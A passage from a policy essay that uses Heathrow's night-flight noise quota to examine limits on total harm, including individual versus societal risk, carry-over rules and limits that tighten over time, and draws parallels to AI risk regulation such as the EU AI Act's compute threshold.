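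Regulators can limit total harm without proving what each act caused, as long as they assign each act a reasonable number of points. Critics also object that regulators must measure harm and attribute it to somebody, but Heathrow's limit on night flights works without tracing a resident's bad night to a particular flight. The government assigns points to each type of aircraft based on certification tests, and a flight uses up those points whether or not it wakes anyone. Regulators can also correct a value that turns out to be wrong. In 2018 the government began counting some quiet aircraft that had previously been exempt, at an eighth of a point each.

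This reply is weaker for AI, because there is no equivalent of a noise certificate. A regulator that adopted CENTRY's separate risk budgets for datasets, hardware and models would need to keep an up-to-date numerical estimate for each part. Verbal ratings like those in Anthropic's Risk Reports would not be enough.

### Spending the whole budget, or running out

People may treat an allowance as a target, as Schmitt feared they might with Israel's daily limit in Gaza. Heathrow's record suggests that this depends on whether they value the thing being limited. Airlines use nearly all the permitted flights because each one is valuable to them, but they leave much of the noise quota unused because they gain nothing from noise itself.

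An allowance that expires gives people a reason to use it up, so airports can carry over unused flights or points, up to 10%, from one season to the next. This reduces the pressure to use the full allowance, but the department says that airports often use the carry-over to raise their limit for the same season every year.

A limit on the total can also block a valuable act just because it comes late in the period. The night flight rules let an airport exceed its limit by up to 20%, but the excess is deducted from its limit for the following season. Flights within the first 10% are deducted one for one, and any beyond that count double. If Heathrow ran 390 flights over its summer limit of 3,250, it would lose 325 flights for the first 10% and 130 for the remaining 65, or 455 in all.

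Flights in emergencies and some delayed flights are exempt from both limits. Heathrow had 462 exempt night flights in summer 2023, 425 of them because of delays. These flights could wake people just as easily as those that counted. Local residents told the department that the system was open to abuse.

The best defence against this objection is to set the total where further acts would add little value. York Aviation's *The Socio-Economic Impacts of Night Flying* (2026), a modelling study for the department, suggests that the present limits are close to that point. Removing every restriction at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted would bring a welfare gain of about £0.6 billion, partly because the airports have little spare capacity. The study also indicates that much tighter limits would block many valuable flights, since banning scheduled night flights would cost £11.7 billion over ten years.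 It left out the harm from noise, however, so it cannot show whether the present limits are right.

### Individual and societal risk

The most serious objection to limits on total harm is that they can allow heavy harm to a few people. Safety regulators deal with this by separating individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies in a year, from societal risk, which concerns how many people die. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an individual risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public. Its separate criterion for societal risk is that an accident that kills 50 or more people should be less likely than 1 in 5,000 a year.

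That societal criterion covers single disasters, but the distinction also applies to the total harm from many small events. Suppose a regulator allows an industry to cause ten deaths a year.

| How the risk falls | Each person's yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly on 10 million people | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| On 1,000 neighbours of one site | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| On 60 million people, each at the British individual limit | 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 |

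A regulator who cares about both individual risk and total deaths needs a limit on each. The second case meets the total limit but exposes the neighbours to 100 times the individual limit, while the third meets the individual limit but causes 600 times the permitted deaths.

Heathrow's noise quota does not limit how much noise any one person hears. A flight uses the same number of points whether it passes over a neighbourhood that has had no flights that night or one that has had ten. The government judges its policy partly by how many people live where average noise exceeds a set level. The Department for Transport's *Night flight restrictions at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted*, which sets out the 2017 decision, reports that some respondents worried this measure would favour concentrating aircraft over fewer people. The department also maps how many flights exceed 60 decibels in each place.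 Those maps could support a limit for each neighbourhood, but the department does not use them to judge its policy.

A privacy budget, by contrast, limits each person's loss but not the total across people. Epsilon protects everyone in the data, including the most unusual person, so nobody's privacy can be sacrificed to improve the average. But the same epsilon is acceptable for a survey of 1,000 people and for a census of more than 300 million.

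### Limits that tighten with technology

A regulator could lower the per-decision limit as technology improves, rather than limit total harm. The table shows the earlier example of 1,000 possible acts after greater precision has cut every harm tenfold.

| Rule after the tenfold cut | Acts allowed | Total harm | Total harm if proposals double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit stays at 1 per act | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
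| Limit falls to 0.32 per act | 316 | 50 | 100 |
| Limit falls to 0.1 per act | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Total limit of 50 | 316 | 50 | 50 |

If the per-act limit falls as fast as the harms do, the same 100 acts pass as before, and the whole improvement goes into reducing harm. A per-act limit of 0.32 gives the same result as the total limit of 50. A falling limit avoids having to divide up a total, because each act needs only its own approval. But it cannot hold total harm steady if people propose more acts.

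Total limits can tighten too. British governments have generally kept the limit on the number of night flights and cut the noise quota. Heathrow's summer quota was 7,000 points in 1995, 5,100 in 2015 and 2,735 in 2019. The last cut brought the quota close to what airlines were already using, and within a few years their use was well below it again. Governments have mostly cut the quota after aircraft became quieter, so it has probably done little to make them quieter sooner.

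Basing a new limit on current use also penalises airlines for cutting noise early. An airline that buys quieter aircraft helps to shrink everyone's next quota, so it may prefer to wait. Airlines made a similar complaint about "moving the goalposts" when the government decided to assign quota points to aircraft that had previously carried none.

A timetable announced in advance avoids this, because the later limits don't depend on how anyone behaves now. In 2006 the government planned to cut noise quotas by 1% to 13% over six years, according to AEF, a group that campaigns on aviation's environmental effects. One response to the 2024 consultation proposed going much further, by banning half-point aircraft from night flights by 2033 and quarter-point aircraft by 2038. The drawback of a timetable is that the regulator must predict how fast the technology will improve.

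For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to lower the EU's computation threshold as training becomes more efficient, although some have recommended raising it. The European Commission would have to track how much computation a dangerous capability requires and lower the threshold as that amount falls.

### A duty to reduce harm below the limit

Heathrow voluntarily does some of what a duty to reduce harm would require. According to Heathrow's *Night flights*, flights due between 04:30 and 06:00 may not land before 04:30. A landing at 04:00 would use no more points than one at 05:00, so this rule doesn't help the airport stay within either of the government's limits.

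The government's objective for night noise is to limit its harmful effects "and where possible reduce" them. Local MPs argued that leaving Heathrow's limits unchanged could not meet this objective. The Department for Transport replied that noise would fall anyway as airlines bought quieter aircraft, as long as the number of flights could not grow. On that reading, the government could meet its objective without requiring airlines to do more than they already planned. British law also requires noise restrictions to be no stricter than necessary to meet the objective, so a vague objective leads to weak restrictions.

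The EU's AI Act already contains a duty of this kind, to reduce systemic risk. To enforce it against a company that already meets its own risk limit, the Commission would have to judge whether the company could reasonably have done more. Even then, growing use could raise the total harm, as in the worked example.
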